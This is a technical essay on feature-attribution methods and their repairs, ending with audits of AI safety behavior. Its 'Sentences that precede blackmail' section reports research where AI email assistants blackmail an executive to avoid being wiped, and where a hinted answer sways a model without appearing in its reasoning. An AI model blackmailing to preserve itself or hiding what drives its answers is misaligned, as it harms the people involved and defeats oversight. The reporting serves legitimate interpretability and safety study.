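Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between their means is sampling noise and the sign of the score is close to arbitrary. Steering increases the feature, and a linear probe predicts that the effect of this increase has the sign of wⱼ, so the plain weights predicted the direction of the effect much better.

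The importance correlation also has a simpler possible explanation. Sampling noise is larger for features whose activations vary more, and Xie and Al-Moubayed also made larger changes to features with larger typical activations. Large scores could therefore go with large effects even if the SHAP scores reflected nothing about how GPT-2 works.

Scores for single reviews avoid the averaging problem, but they were not much better. Among features active in a review, the correlation between these scores and the direction of zero ablation's effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Another likely cause of the poor agreement is that SHAP explained the probes, not GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that predicts sentiment even if GPT-2 does not use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

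In one test, the researchers used only activations that GPT-2 computed from text in the usual way. They added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activations had changed. It did so in 79% of comparisons for additions but only 52% for deletions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Steering or ablation therefore cannot have caused the failure on deletions.

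Interactions are another cause that does not depend on the distribution. The effect of steering one feature includes its interactions with all the others, whereas a linear probe has no interactions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching has the same problem as the one-at-a-time scores for "never" and "fails". A researcher can copy a component's activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, or do the reverse. The two scores differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

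When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two ways of scoring ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.15 in a larger GPT-2 when the altered prompts used unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that if the effects of the component and the rest of the network add together, the interaction is zero no matter how far the patch moves the activation.

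Unnatural activations may still explain part of the gap. With the linear probe, only steering can introduce them, because filling in features from other reviews does no harm in a linear model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. But the proof gives little indication of how large the problem is. There are only countably many prompts, while activations vary continuously, so even a tiny amount of steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could.

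Luo and colleagues trained a model on a billion natural activations and used it to move steered activations back towards the natural range. When they steered Llama with 500 sparse-autoencoder directions, this correction produced the intended concepts more strongly at the same level of fluency, so unnatural activations contribute to steering failures. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not make such a correction, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the remaining gap it would close.

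## Repairs and what each one changes

Researchers have tried to repair masking scores by drawing more realistic replacements, shuffling inputs less freely, comparing only real cases, training the model on masked inputs, or correcting its outputs afterwards. Each repair reduces the model's exposure to unfamiliar inputs or the harm those inputs do. Most also change what the score measures, so a repaired score can differ from the original even where the original had no extrapolation error.

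### Estimating the conditional distribution

When inputs are continuous, few cases match the visible values exactly, so analysts have to estimate the conditional averages. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from February 2026, compares two families of estimators.

The first family draws replacements for the hidden inputs, runs the model on each completed case and averages the outputs. Methods differ in where the draws come from:

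- The empirical method uses training cases that resemble the visible inputs.
- Parametric methods assume a shape for the joint distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and use its conditional formula.
- Generative methods train a second model, such as a variational autoencoder, to produce plausible values.

The comparison also includes an independence method, which ignores the visible inputs when it draws. This is the interventional fill under another name.

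The second family estimates the conditional average without random draws. It trains a regression to predict the model's output from the visible inputs alone, which works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. Separate regression trains a new model for every set S, which means 16,382 models for 14 inputs. Surrogate regression trains one model for all sets, using many copies of the data with different inputs blanked out and markers showing which are blank.

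With TabPFN, separate regression takes much less computation. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a new table, it reads the rows as context and makes predictions without further training.

In a simulation with eight normally distributed inputs, where the exact scores are known, the methods that assumed normality did best. They did notably worse when the inputs followed a different distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods.

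Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so the paper measures how far each estimate v̂(S) lies from the full output f(x). Apart from sampling noise, this error has two parts:

average of (f − v̂)² = average of (f − v)² + average of (v − v̂)²

On a dataset of abalones (sea snails) whose measurements are highly correlated, ignoring this dependence gave an error of 9.14, compared with 1.18 for the best earlier method and 1.14 for TabPFN. Part of this error is the same for every method. The earlier method took about 12 hours on an ordinary processor, and TabPFN took four minutes on a graphics card.

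On a wine dataset, TabPFN's best error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests and 0.145 for ignoring the dependence between features. TabPFN therefore achieved only about a fifth of the forests' improvement, so the paper understates the gap when it describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based methods. The model being explained was also a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN is better at following smooth functions.

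When the researchers masked features by marking whole columns as missing, the error of TabPFN 2.5 on the abalone data rose above 5. They suspect that the model's training tables rarely had entire columns missing. Adding examples with blank columns to the context brought the error back to about 1.2.

### Confidence intervals for conditional scores

Gnasso estimates an input's importance across a whole dataset and measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The method fits a Gaussian copula, which means it transforms each input to follow a normal distribution and assumes that the transformed inputs are jointly normal. It then draws B replacements for the hidden inputs and averages the model's outputs to get v̂.

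The squared error (f − v̂)² is too large on average, because v̂ contains random noise from the draws. The excess is the variance of a single draw divided by B, or 0.05 if the variance is 1 and B is 20. To remove it, Gnasso splits the draws into two halves and multiplies their errors:

(f − v̂ₐ)(f − v̂_b)

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on average.

With 500 cases and independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.6, the figures were 93% and 78%, and at 0.9 they fell to 73% and 68%.

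The intervals also fail if the assumed copula is wrong. When Gnasso simulated two inputs that were more closely tied at low values than at high ones, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot reproduce, coverage fell to 80% and 88%. Gnasso proves a bound on this error, but the bound depends on how far the assumed copula is from the true one, which an analyst with real data doesn't know.

### Restricted permutations and knockoffs

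Permutation importance creates strange cases because it shuffles an input without regard to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle only the part of the input that the others cannot predict:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, so that its lowest value becomes the lowest value of a bell curve, and so on.
2. Predict the scores of input j from the scores of the other inputs.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases.
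4. Add each shuffled error to the prediction and convert the result back to the original scale.

In the normal pair with a correlation of 0.9, a case with X₁ = 2 has a predicted X₂ of 1.8. Adding an error of −0.5 from another case gives X₂ = 1.3, whereas ordinary shuffling might have given −2. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if a Gaussian copula describes the data, the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones.

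The second method uses knockoffs, artificial columns that imitate how the original columns depend on one another. It replaces input j with its knockoff and measures how much the model's error rises.

Both methods change what the score measures. For a perfect predictor and squared error, restricted permutation importance is twice the variance that input j still causes once the other inputs are known. Dividing that variance by the output's variance gives the total Sobol' index.

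In the earlier ten-input simulation, the true restricted importance of x₁ is 0.17 when the inputs are independent, but about 0.03 when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. The importance of x₇ is then about 0.04, so x₁ ranks below x₇ even though its coefficient is twice as large. Hooker and colleagues, who designed the simulation, had wanted x₁ to rank above x₇. The restricted scores of the linear model and the neural network came close to the true values, while those of the random forest varied more.

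The repairs are less consistent on real data. In the linear regression that used products of inputs to predict Boston house prices, the share of land zoned for large lots had an importance of about 220. Restricted permutation cut this to 0.72, but knockoffs cut it only to 54. Both methods rely on the same Gaussian copula, so the gap suggests that at least one was still producing unusual houses.

Borgonovo and colleagues also state that knockoff scores equal twice the total index, but this requires a further condition. By the usual definition, an exact copy of the data is a valid set of knockoffs, and replacing a column with itself gives a score of zero whatever the total index is.

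Restricting the shuffle can lower an input's importance score even when extrapolation had not inflated it. In an exact linear model of the normal pair, the restriction cuts the score by 81%, although the model extrapolates perfectly.

Another proposal in the same paper stays closer to the original question. It divides an input's range into short intervals, moves each case only from one end of an interval to the other, and averages the squared slopes of the output. This index gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅ even at a correlation of 0.9, the ranking Hooker and colleagues wanted. But the index describes only small changes, so it is of little use for a yes/no input, and its value depends on the width of the intervals. A related index that averages squared changes instead of slopes was far from its target.

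### Comparing real cases only

Even a good conditional estimator may produce a case that could not exist. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, avoid this with cohort Shapley, a method that uses only cases already in the dataset. It starts with all of them and, for each input revealed, keeps only those similar to the target on that input. The value v(S) is the average prediction for the remaining cases, called the cohort.

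Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three yes/no inputs and the model f = x₁ − 2x₂, which ignores x₃. The target is (0, 0, 0). Of the eight possible combinations, (1, 1, 0) never occurs, and the other seven occur once each.

| Inputs that must match | Cases in the cohort | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | 4 | −1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 3 | −1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 0 |
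| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | −1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are −0.55 for x₁, 0.95 for x₂ and 0.03 for x₃. The model doesn't use x₃, but x₃ has a small positive Shapley value because matching on it first raises the average from −3/7 to −1/3. If all eight combinations occurred equally often, its Shapley value would be zero.

For yes/no inputs, "similar" can mean equal. For continuous inputs, the analyst has to choose how close two values must be, and this choice can decide which input looks more important. One example is the model f = x₁ at the point (1, 1), with the normal pair and a very large dataset. If similarity requires nearly equal values on both inputs, x₁ gets 0.55 and x₂ gets 0.45, the usual conditional scores. If instead two cases count as similar on x₁ whenever both values are positive, while x₂ must still match closely, the average prediction is 0.80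 when only x₁ must match, 0.90 when only x₂ must, and 0.92 when both must. The scores become 0.41 for x₁ and 0.51 for x₂, so x₂ gets the higher score even though the model ignores it.

Defining similarity more strictly for every input does not solve this, because cohorts shrink until they contain only the target. Mase and colleagues cite research on related problems where using more than about five or ten groups per variable brought little benefit. They prefer visible groups to a second black box that estimates conditional distributions, and an auditor can check who is in each cohort.

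Cohort Shapley and baseline Shapley ranked the inputs differently for one Boston neighborhood. The model predicted a price of $28,380 there, but $14,170 for an artificial neighborhood that kept some of its features and replaced the rest, including the crime rate, with average values. No real neighborhood resembled this combination. The crime rate was the most important input in the baseline scores and one of the least important in the cohort scores. The model hardly used the share of land zoned for large lots, and that input's baseline score was zero. Its cohort score was among the three highest because neighborhoods with large lots have fewer residents of low social status, and the model does use the share of such residents.

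Cohort Shapley needs only a list of inputs and predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS without access to the program. But like other conditional scores, cohort scores are the same for the four alarm programs that agree on every past reading.

### Training the model on masked inputs

The repairs described so far don't change the model. Another option is to include masked inputs in its training. Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper, also led by Andreas Madsen, with doing this during fine-tuning. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked text from the start. Guide Labs builds the model and also wrote the August 2026 report on it.

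Most language models learn to predict the next word of intact text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore missing text. For each training passage, the procedure draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability t. The model then predicts the original tokens, and its loss is

average over the masked tokens of −log p(original token | visible text)

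The model therefore learns that the mask token means there is no information at that position. To score an input token, Guide Labs replaces it with the mask token and measures how much the output token's score falls.

Training a model on masked text largely answers the objection that its responses to such text depend on chance details of how it was trained. The data now determine the right response to a common pattern of masks, so two models that have both learned the task well must respond to it similarly. This argument is weaker for rare patterns. Developers also have to keep masking text in later stages of training, or the model's responses may change.

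The repair makes the masked outputs meaningful, but it does not change how an explanation method combines them. A method that masks one token at a time would still count the interaction between "never" and "fails" twice.

It also requires control over training. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Some of the gap may come from other design features, such as a layer that expresses the model's predictions in terms of human-readable concepts.

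Masked training can take much less compute for small models, but it does not always remove the bias. Sridhar and colleagues trained their medical models further on inputs with each feature hidden half the time. The remaining missingness bias was 0.0007 for brain scans, but 0.17 and 0.15 for the two sets of exam questions.

### Correcting the outputs afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, leaves the model's weights unchanged. They presented it at the 2026 ICLR conference as evidence that missingness bias is often a superficial error in the output rather than a deep flaw in what the model has learned.

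A classifier with m classes produces m raw scores, called logits, which I will write as z. MCal adds one more step:

R(z) = Wz + b

Here W is an m × m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. To fit them, Sridhar and colleagues give the classifier both a clean input x and a masked copy x′. They choose W and b so that the corrected output for x′ predicts the class that the same classifier chose for x. The loss is the cross-entropy:

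−log(corrected probability, given x′, of the class chosen for x)

Fitting the correction requires no true labels, and the correction for a two-class classifier has only six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate because the bias grows with the amount of masking.

They prove that the loss is convex, so any minimum that training finds is as good as any other. This follows because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and the corrected logits are linear in W and b. Convexity does not guarantee a single solution, although they suggest it does, because adding the same number to every entry of b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the correction can separate the classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as W grows and never reaches a minimum. The theorem is about fitting the correction and does not show that the resulting explanations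 are right.

Across the eight medical datasets, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, although retraining did best on brain scans. MCal also improved accuracy at every masking rate. On the brain scans, it led LIME and SHAP to rank highest patches that better preserved the classifier's original confidence when the rest of the image was masked. This is weak evidence for MCal because it learns to make masked inputs reproduce the original prediction, which is almost what the test measures.

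The correction also has a limited effect on how patches are ranked. Suppose a classifier returns a single log-odds score, and MCal adds an amount that depends only on how many patches are hidden. Each patch is equally likely to be revealed at any position in the order, so every patch's Shapley value changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if MCal also scales the scores differently at different masking rates, or mixes the logits of several classes.

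For the same reason, MCal can remove an average shift while leaving errors in individual importance scores. If hiding patch A wrongly lowers the log-odds by 4 and hiding patch B wrongly lowers them by 2, adding 3 to both makes the average error zero but leaves A's score 1 too high and B's 1 too low.

MCal also needs the logits, which are unavailable for many commercial language models. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix W would have 10 billion entries. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W when there are many classes.

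### Why learned repairs become conditional

Masked training, surrogate regression and MCal all fit a predictor to masked inputs. The loss function determines what such a predictor learns. Consider all training cases with the same visible part, and let p(y) be the share of them whose target is y. If the predictor gives y the probability q(y), its average cross-entropy loss on these cases is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

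The first term on the right does not depend on the predictor. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only if q equals p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches p(y), the conditional probability of the target given what remains visible. With squared error, as in surrogate regression, the output approaches the conditional average for the same reason.

The result assumes that the masks do not depend on the hidden values. If a procedure masked mostly negative words, the mask itself would indicate that a hidden word was probably negative.

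It also matters whether scores are computed from probabilities or log-odds. Suppose the probability of an answer is either 0.99 or 0.5, with equal chances, depending on the hidden word. A model trained with cross-entropy learns the average probability, 0.745, whose log-odds are 1.07, but the average of the two log-odds is 2.30. Scores computed from log-odds, as many are, therefore still differ from conditional Shapley values of the log-odds.

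Correlated inputs can now share credit. In the earlier example, two sensors always agree and the alarm program reads only x₁. A flexible predictor trained on masked readings learns to predict from either sensor alone whether the alarm will sound. The table gives the results at (1, 1).

| Repair | v(neither) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline of zero) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
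| Predictor trained on masked readings | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| MCal | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | (2/3, 0) |

MCal gives a different result because its correction uses only the program's output, not the sensor readings. I assume that MCal fits a single correction, with each sensor hidden half the time and replaced by zero. The program then returns 0 in three quarters of the training cases, and in a third of those the alarm sounded on the clean readings. The corrected value for a 0 is therefore 1/3, regardless of x₂.

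MCal thus also learns a conditional probability, but it conditions on the original model's response to the masked input. This prevents x₂ from being credited in the example, but MCal cannot restore information that the response has lost. If masked images of a brain with a tumor and a healthy brain produce the same logits, no correction to those logits can distinguish the two images.

### True labels and the model's own predictions

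A learned repair also depends on whether it is trained to predict the true labels or the model's outputs. Suppose a hospital's classifier labels every scan from one machine "healthy", although 30% of those patients have tumors. If we hide everything in one of these scans except a mark that identifies the machine, a predictor trained on the true diagnoses will return a 30% chance of a tumor, and one trained on the classifier's outputs will return zero. An auditor looking for the classifier's mistake needs the second predictor, because the first estimates how often the patients have tumors, not how the classifier labels their scans.

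The two agree if the classifier already returns the correct probability for every complete input and the second predictor learns from those probabilities. They can still differ if the second predictor learns only from the class the classifier chooses, as MCal does. For example, if a classifier gives every patient a 60% chance of having a tumor, MCal's target is always "tumor", so the corrected probability moves towards 100%.

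Training a model on masked inputs and true labels creates a new model. If a hospital trains a copy of its classifier on masked scans but keeps using the original, explanations of the copy may not apply to the original. Steerling-8B avoids this problem because the model people use is the same one that was trained on masked inputs.

Whether MCal still explains the original model depends on how people use it. Sridhar and colleagues say that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version to replace the original. In that case, explanations of the corrected version explain the model in use. If the hospital keeps the original and applies the correction only to masked scans, its ordinary predictions stay the same. The scores then reflect what the original would probably decide on the full scan, inferred from its response to the masked one. They no longer show how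 the original responds to masking, so they could hide a weakness if scans sometimes arrive with black areas.

| Repair | What the score measures | Does the model need retraining? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional estimators | Expected output given the visible inputs | No | Gives credit to unused inputs; unreliable when inputs are nearly identical |
| Restricted permutations and knockoffs | Information that only this input provides | No | Two near-copies both look unimportant; relies on a Gaussian copula |
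| Small steps around real cases | Average slope of the output | No | Misses the effect of large changes; depends on the interval width |
| Cohort Shapley | Average prediction for similar real cases | No, and it does not need access to the model | Depends on the definition of similarity; cohorts can be very small |
| Training on masked inputs | Probability of the target given the visible inputs | Yes | Describes the new model; less reliable for rare masks |
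| MCal | Likely decision on the full input, given the response to the masked one | No, but it adds a fitted layer | Cannot restore lost information; corrects average shifts better than individual ones |

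## What an audit of safety-relevant behavior can conclude

Researchers now apply attribution to behavior that matters for safety. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing what led an AI agent to act as it did, contains 532 unsafe actions, 410 refusals and 409 ordinary actions. Before computing a score for any of them, an auditor has to choose an estimand, the quantity the score should measure. Three questions are common, and each has a different estimand.

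| Audit question | Estimand | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this input? | Change in the output when only this entry changes | Direct changes to the entry; baseline or interventional scores, with limits described below |
| Does the output carry this information? | Change in the expected output when someone learns the input's value | Conditional scores, including cohort Shapley |
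| Would the behavior change in cases that can occur? | Difference in behavior between two realistic cases | Pairs of realistic inputs |

The answers can differ for the same model. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's neighborhood but not their race, and the two are related. The model does not use race, but its decisions still carry information about it. Correcting the race recorded in the applicant's file would not change the decision, though moving to another neighborhood might.

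The question also determines what to compare the behavior with. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) compares an agent's action with a different alternative for each kind of question. If an auditor asks what led to an unsafe action, the alternative is to avoid the action and follow the safety rules. If the auditor asks where one detail of the action came from, the alternative is an action that does not commit to that detail. The method then gives a model a multiple-choice question about what the assistant should do next and measures how strongly the model favors the actual action. A model's answer may differ from how it acts.

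### Race and the COMPAS ratings

Mase and colleagues examined whether ratings from COMPAS, the system that predicts reoffending, carry information about race. They used records of 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, which listed each person's race, gender, age group, number of previous crimes and type of charge. They counted a rating in the top six of ten risk levels as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

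Race was not an input to COMPAS. Cohort Shapley, which averages predictions over people who match the defendant on the known features, still gave race a positive score for every Black defendant and a negative score for every White one. The scores averaged +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for White defendants, with predictions coded as 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending.

Like other conditional scores, these scores show that race helps predict the rating, but not why it does. Mase and colleagues warn that a variable not among the five they used could change the size or even the sign of such effects.

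The researchers also scored race for whether people actually reoffended, and got +0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for White ones. Subtracting race's score for the prediction from these scores gives its score for the error, which is the outcome minus the prediction. That score averaged −0.035 for Black defendants and +0.054 for White ones. By this measure, the predictions were too high for Black defendants and too low for White ones. The result depends partly on where the researchers set the cutoff between high and low risk.

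Even an accurate measurement of these errors would not settle whether COMPAS is fair, because common definitions of fairness conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of predicted reoffenders who do reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the system misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in every group, 60% of the people a system flags go on to reoffend (PPV) and the system misses 40% of those who reoffend (FNR). It then wrongly flags 40% of non-reoffenders in a group where half reoffend, but 27% in a group where 40% do. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They add that cohort Shapley does not address whether a defendant would have received a different rating if their race had been different.

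An interventional score for race would correctly be zero, but that would not rule out discrimination, because other inputs can stand in for a protected attribute (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). A model can also favor a group through one input and penalize it through another, so that its approval rates look equal.

To detect this, Ferrara trains a second classifier to guess people's group from the Shapley values behind the model's decisions about them, and says that success proves the model treats the groups differently. Whether it does depends on what counts as different treatment. If a model returns an applicant's income, the Shapley value for income is that income minus the average. When incomes differ between groups, the second classifier will often guess the group correctly, even though the model applies the same formula to everyone. Another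 of Ferrara's tests checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership among people with the same task-relevant features. This is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but someone has to decide which features are relevant to the task.

### Scores that miss the model's response

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an interventional score may not show how a model responds to an input, even when the auditor has full access to the model.

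Even in a model with only one input, that input can have a Shapley value of zero when the output depends on it. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and compare f = x² with g = 2 − x². At x = 1 both models return 1, which is also their average output over the data. With a single input, the Shapley value is the output minus that average, so x scores zero in both models. But raising x from 1 to 2 raises f to 4 and lowers g to −2. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the output responds to x, or in which direction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with several inputs in which the only relevant one has a SHAP score of zero.

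This failure occurs because the score compares the case with the whole population, whereas the auditor wants to know what happens near the case. Impossible inputs don't cause it, since every value of x in the example is realistic.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output. Linear here means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any response near x and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with that response and that score, because its outputs elsewhere can be chosen to produce the score.

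Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with x. Let the specificity be the chance of correctly recognizing a rising model, and the sensitivity the chance of correctly recognizing a falling one, each for the least favorable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip does equally well. The theorem doesn't cover conditional scores, because they can be nonzero for an input that an additive model doesn't use. But they equal interventional scores when there is only one input, so they also fail in the x² example.

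A result about the worst-case model might not matter for models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether explanation methods could identify if the output rose or fell and if it was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests varied single pixels, so they provide little evidence about larger regions.

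Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output changes no faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, without false alarms. Testing a change to a single input takes far fewer runs, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

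Low scores are even weaker evidence when a developer has a reason to hide what a model relies on. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have built models that rely on a sensitive attribute even though such explanations don't show it.

### Sentences that precede blackmail

Repeated runs are also useful for language models that write out their reasoning before they act. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at 5 p.m. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The paper examines whether such sentences contribute to the decision to blackmail.

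Researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence in a trace, they cut the trace just before it and had the model write 100 new continuations. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes when the replacement sentence has a different meaning and the distribution when the original sentence stays.

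This simple measure gave all kinds of sentences roughly similar importance. But a model may return to the same idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues also counted how many rounds of rewriting it took to remove an idea, and calculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail otherwise happens half the time, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about four percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that state a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, scored higher.

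In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning or taken from the same model in a different context had effects near zero on the final decision. They then let the model propose its own next sentences and selected those with the intended meaning. These had larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior entirely.

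Choosing sentences the model could have written is similar to a conditional fill, but has the advantage that the distribution comes from the model itself. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial sentences can understate or distort the influence of reasoning.

### Larger effects and truer effects

A larger measured effect is not necessarily more accurate, because the inserted sentences differ in content as well as in how natural they are. One handwritten sentence is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one of the model's own, "However, that's speculative", refers to a particular plan. The model's sentence might have more influence because it is more specific.

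The models also responded to the artificial sentences. In the blackmail scenario, 62% to 65% of these sentences changed the plan in the text immediately after them, compared with 67% of the model's own sentences. On mathematics problems, 65% of handwritten sentences changed the plan and 9% had no effect, compared with 55% and 32% of the model's own. If a larger effect always meant a more accurate test, handwritten sentences would be the better test on mathematics problems, at least by this measure.

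The model's own sentences are the right choice for showing what happens when the model comes to doubt its plan in the ordinary course of its reasoning. Before using inserted doubts as a safeguard, a developer needs to know how the model responds to a doubt it didn't write, which handwritten sentences show.

The importance measure has another problem, because it selects continuations by something that happens later. Suppose removing a planning sentence has no effect, and half of the continuations end in blackmail either way. If 80% of those that end in blackmail mention the plan again, but only 10% of the others do, then among continuations that never mention it,

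share ending in blackmail = (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

The measure compares this 18% with the original 50% and gives the sentence an importance of 0.22, although removing it changed nothing. A model can hardly blackmail someone without making a plan, so this selection may account for at least part of the high importance of planning sentences.

The finding about self-preservation is more robust, because the scores were close to zero even though selection would usually make a sentence look more important. Macar and colleagues also found almost no effect when they inserted self-preservation sentences directly, without selecting by later content.

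But this result concerns what the model writes, and the threat of shutdown could still influence the decision without appearing in the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than definitive. One could test the threat's effect by comparing the scenario with a version in which nobody plans to wipe the assistant.

Another of their experiments shows that information can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and chose 40 cases in which it gave the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and asked the same questions again, with part of that reasoning already filled in. The more reasoning they filled in, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.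 An auditor who only searches the reasoning for a mention of the hint would miss its influence.

### Changing the name on a résumé

Some audits need no masking. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the same résumé under names that Americans typically associate with Black or White men or women, and had it decide whether to interview the person for an IT job. A résumé with a different name is still an ordinary input, so any difference between the answers shows how the model behaves on inputs it could receive in practice.

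To see how the name affected the decision, they generated 500 reasoning traces for each name on each of eight résumés and grouped the sentences by meaning. They estimated each group's effect by comparing the chance of a "yes" just before and just after a sentence from that group. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise that chance, with a correlation of 0.25. A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

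The swap is strong evidence, but the account of how it works is less certain. A correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the variation between groups of sentences unexplained. The comparison also changes race and gender together, so it cannot separate their effects. Macar and colleagues chose résumés on which the model's answers varied, so the results may not apply to clear-cut applications.

### How analysts judge the scores

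Even well-chosen scores have to be useful to the people who read them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The reviewers judged whether each case was risky, using a screen that differed only in which scores it showed, if any.

No variant of the explanation reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. With conditional scores, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. Reviewers were most likely to call the scores clear when each hidden value came from a different case. That method ignores all dependence between inputs, so the clarity of the scores is a poor guide to whether the masked inputs were realistic.

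The study warns of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reason for concern, but it does not by itself show that reviewers followed the model's mistakes more often. The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out modest gains or losses. The reviewers were judging cases, not auditing the model, so the scores might still help someone investigate how the model works.

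### A worked audit

Suppose a company uses a classifier to block dangerous requests to a chatbot. Users complain that it blocks harmless programming questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The numbers below are invented.

The auditor asks whether the word "kill" causes the classifier to block harmless programming questions, because "Is the classifier biased against programmers?" is too vague to test. The estimand is the change in the share of these programming questions that the classifier blocks when "stop" replaces "kill".

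The auditor plans to use masking scores to choose which words to test more closely. To measure how unusual each masked version is, the auditor uses a language model trained on real requests and takes the average −log p per token. This average is below 6 for 99% of real requests. It is about 9 when words are replaced with mask tokens, 7 when they are deleted, and 4 when they are replaced with words from real requests that match the visible text.

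**Several fills.** The auditor masks "kill" and "Python process" and leaves "How do I" visible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) advises scoring correlated inputs as a group, so the auditor treats "Python process" as one unit. The classifier outputs log-odds and blocks a request if they are positive.

| Fill | Neither visible | Only "kill" | Only "Python process" | Both | Shapley value of "kill" | Interaction |
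|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| Deletion | −2.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 3.75 | −2.5 |
| Words from real requests | −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

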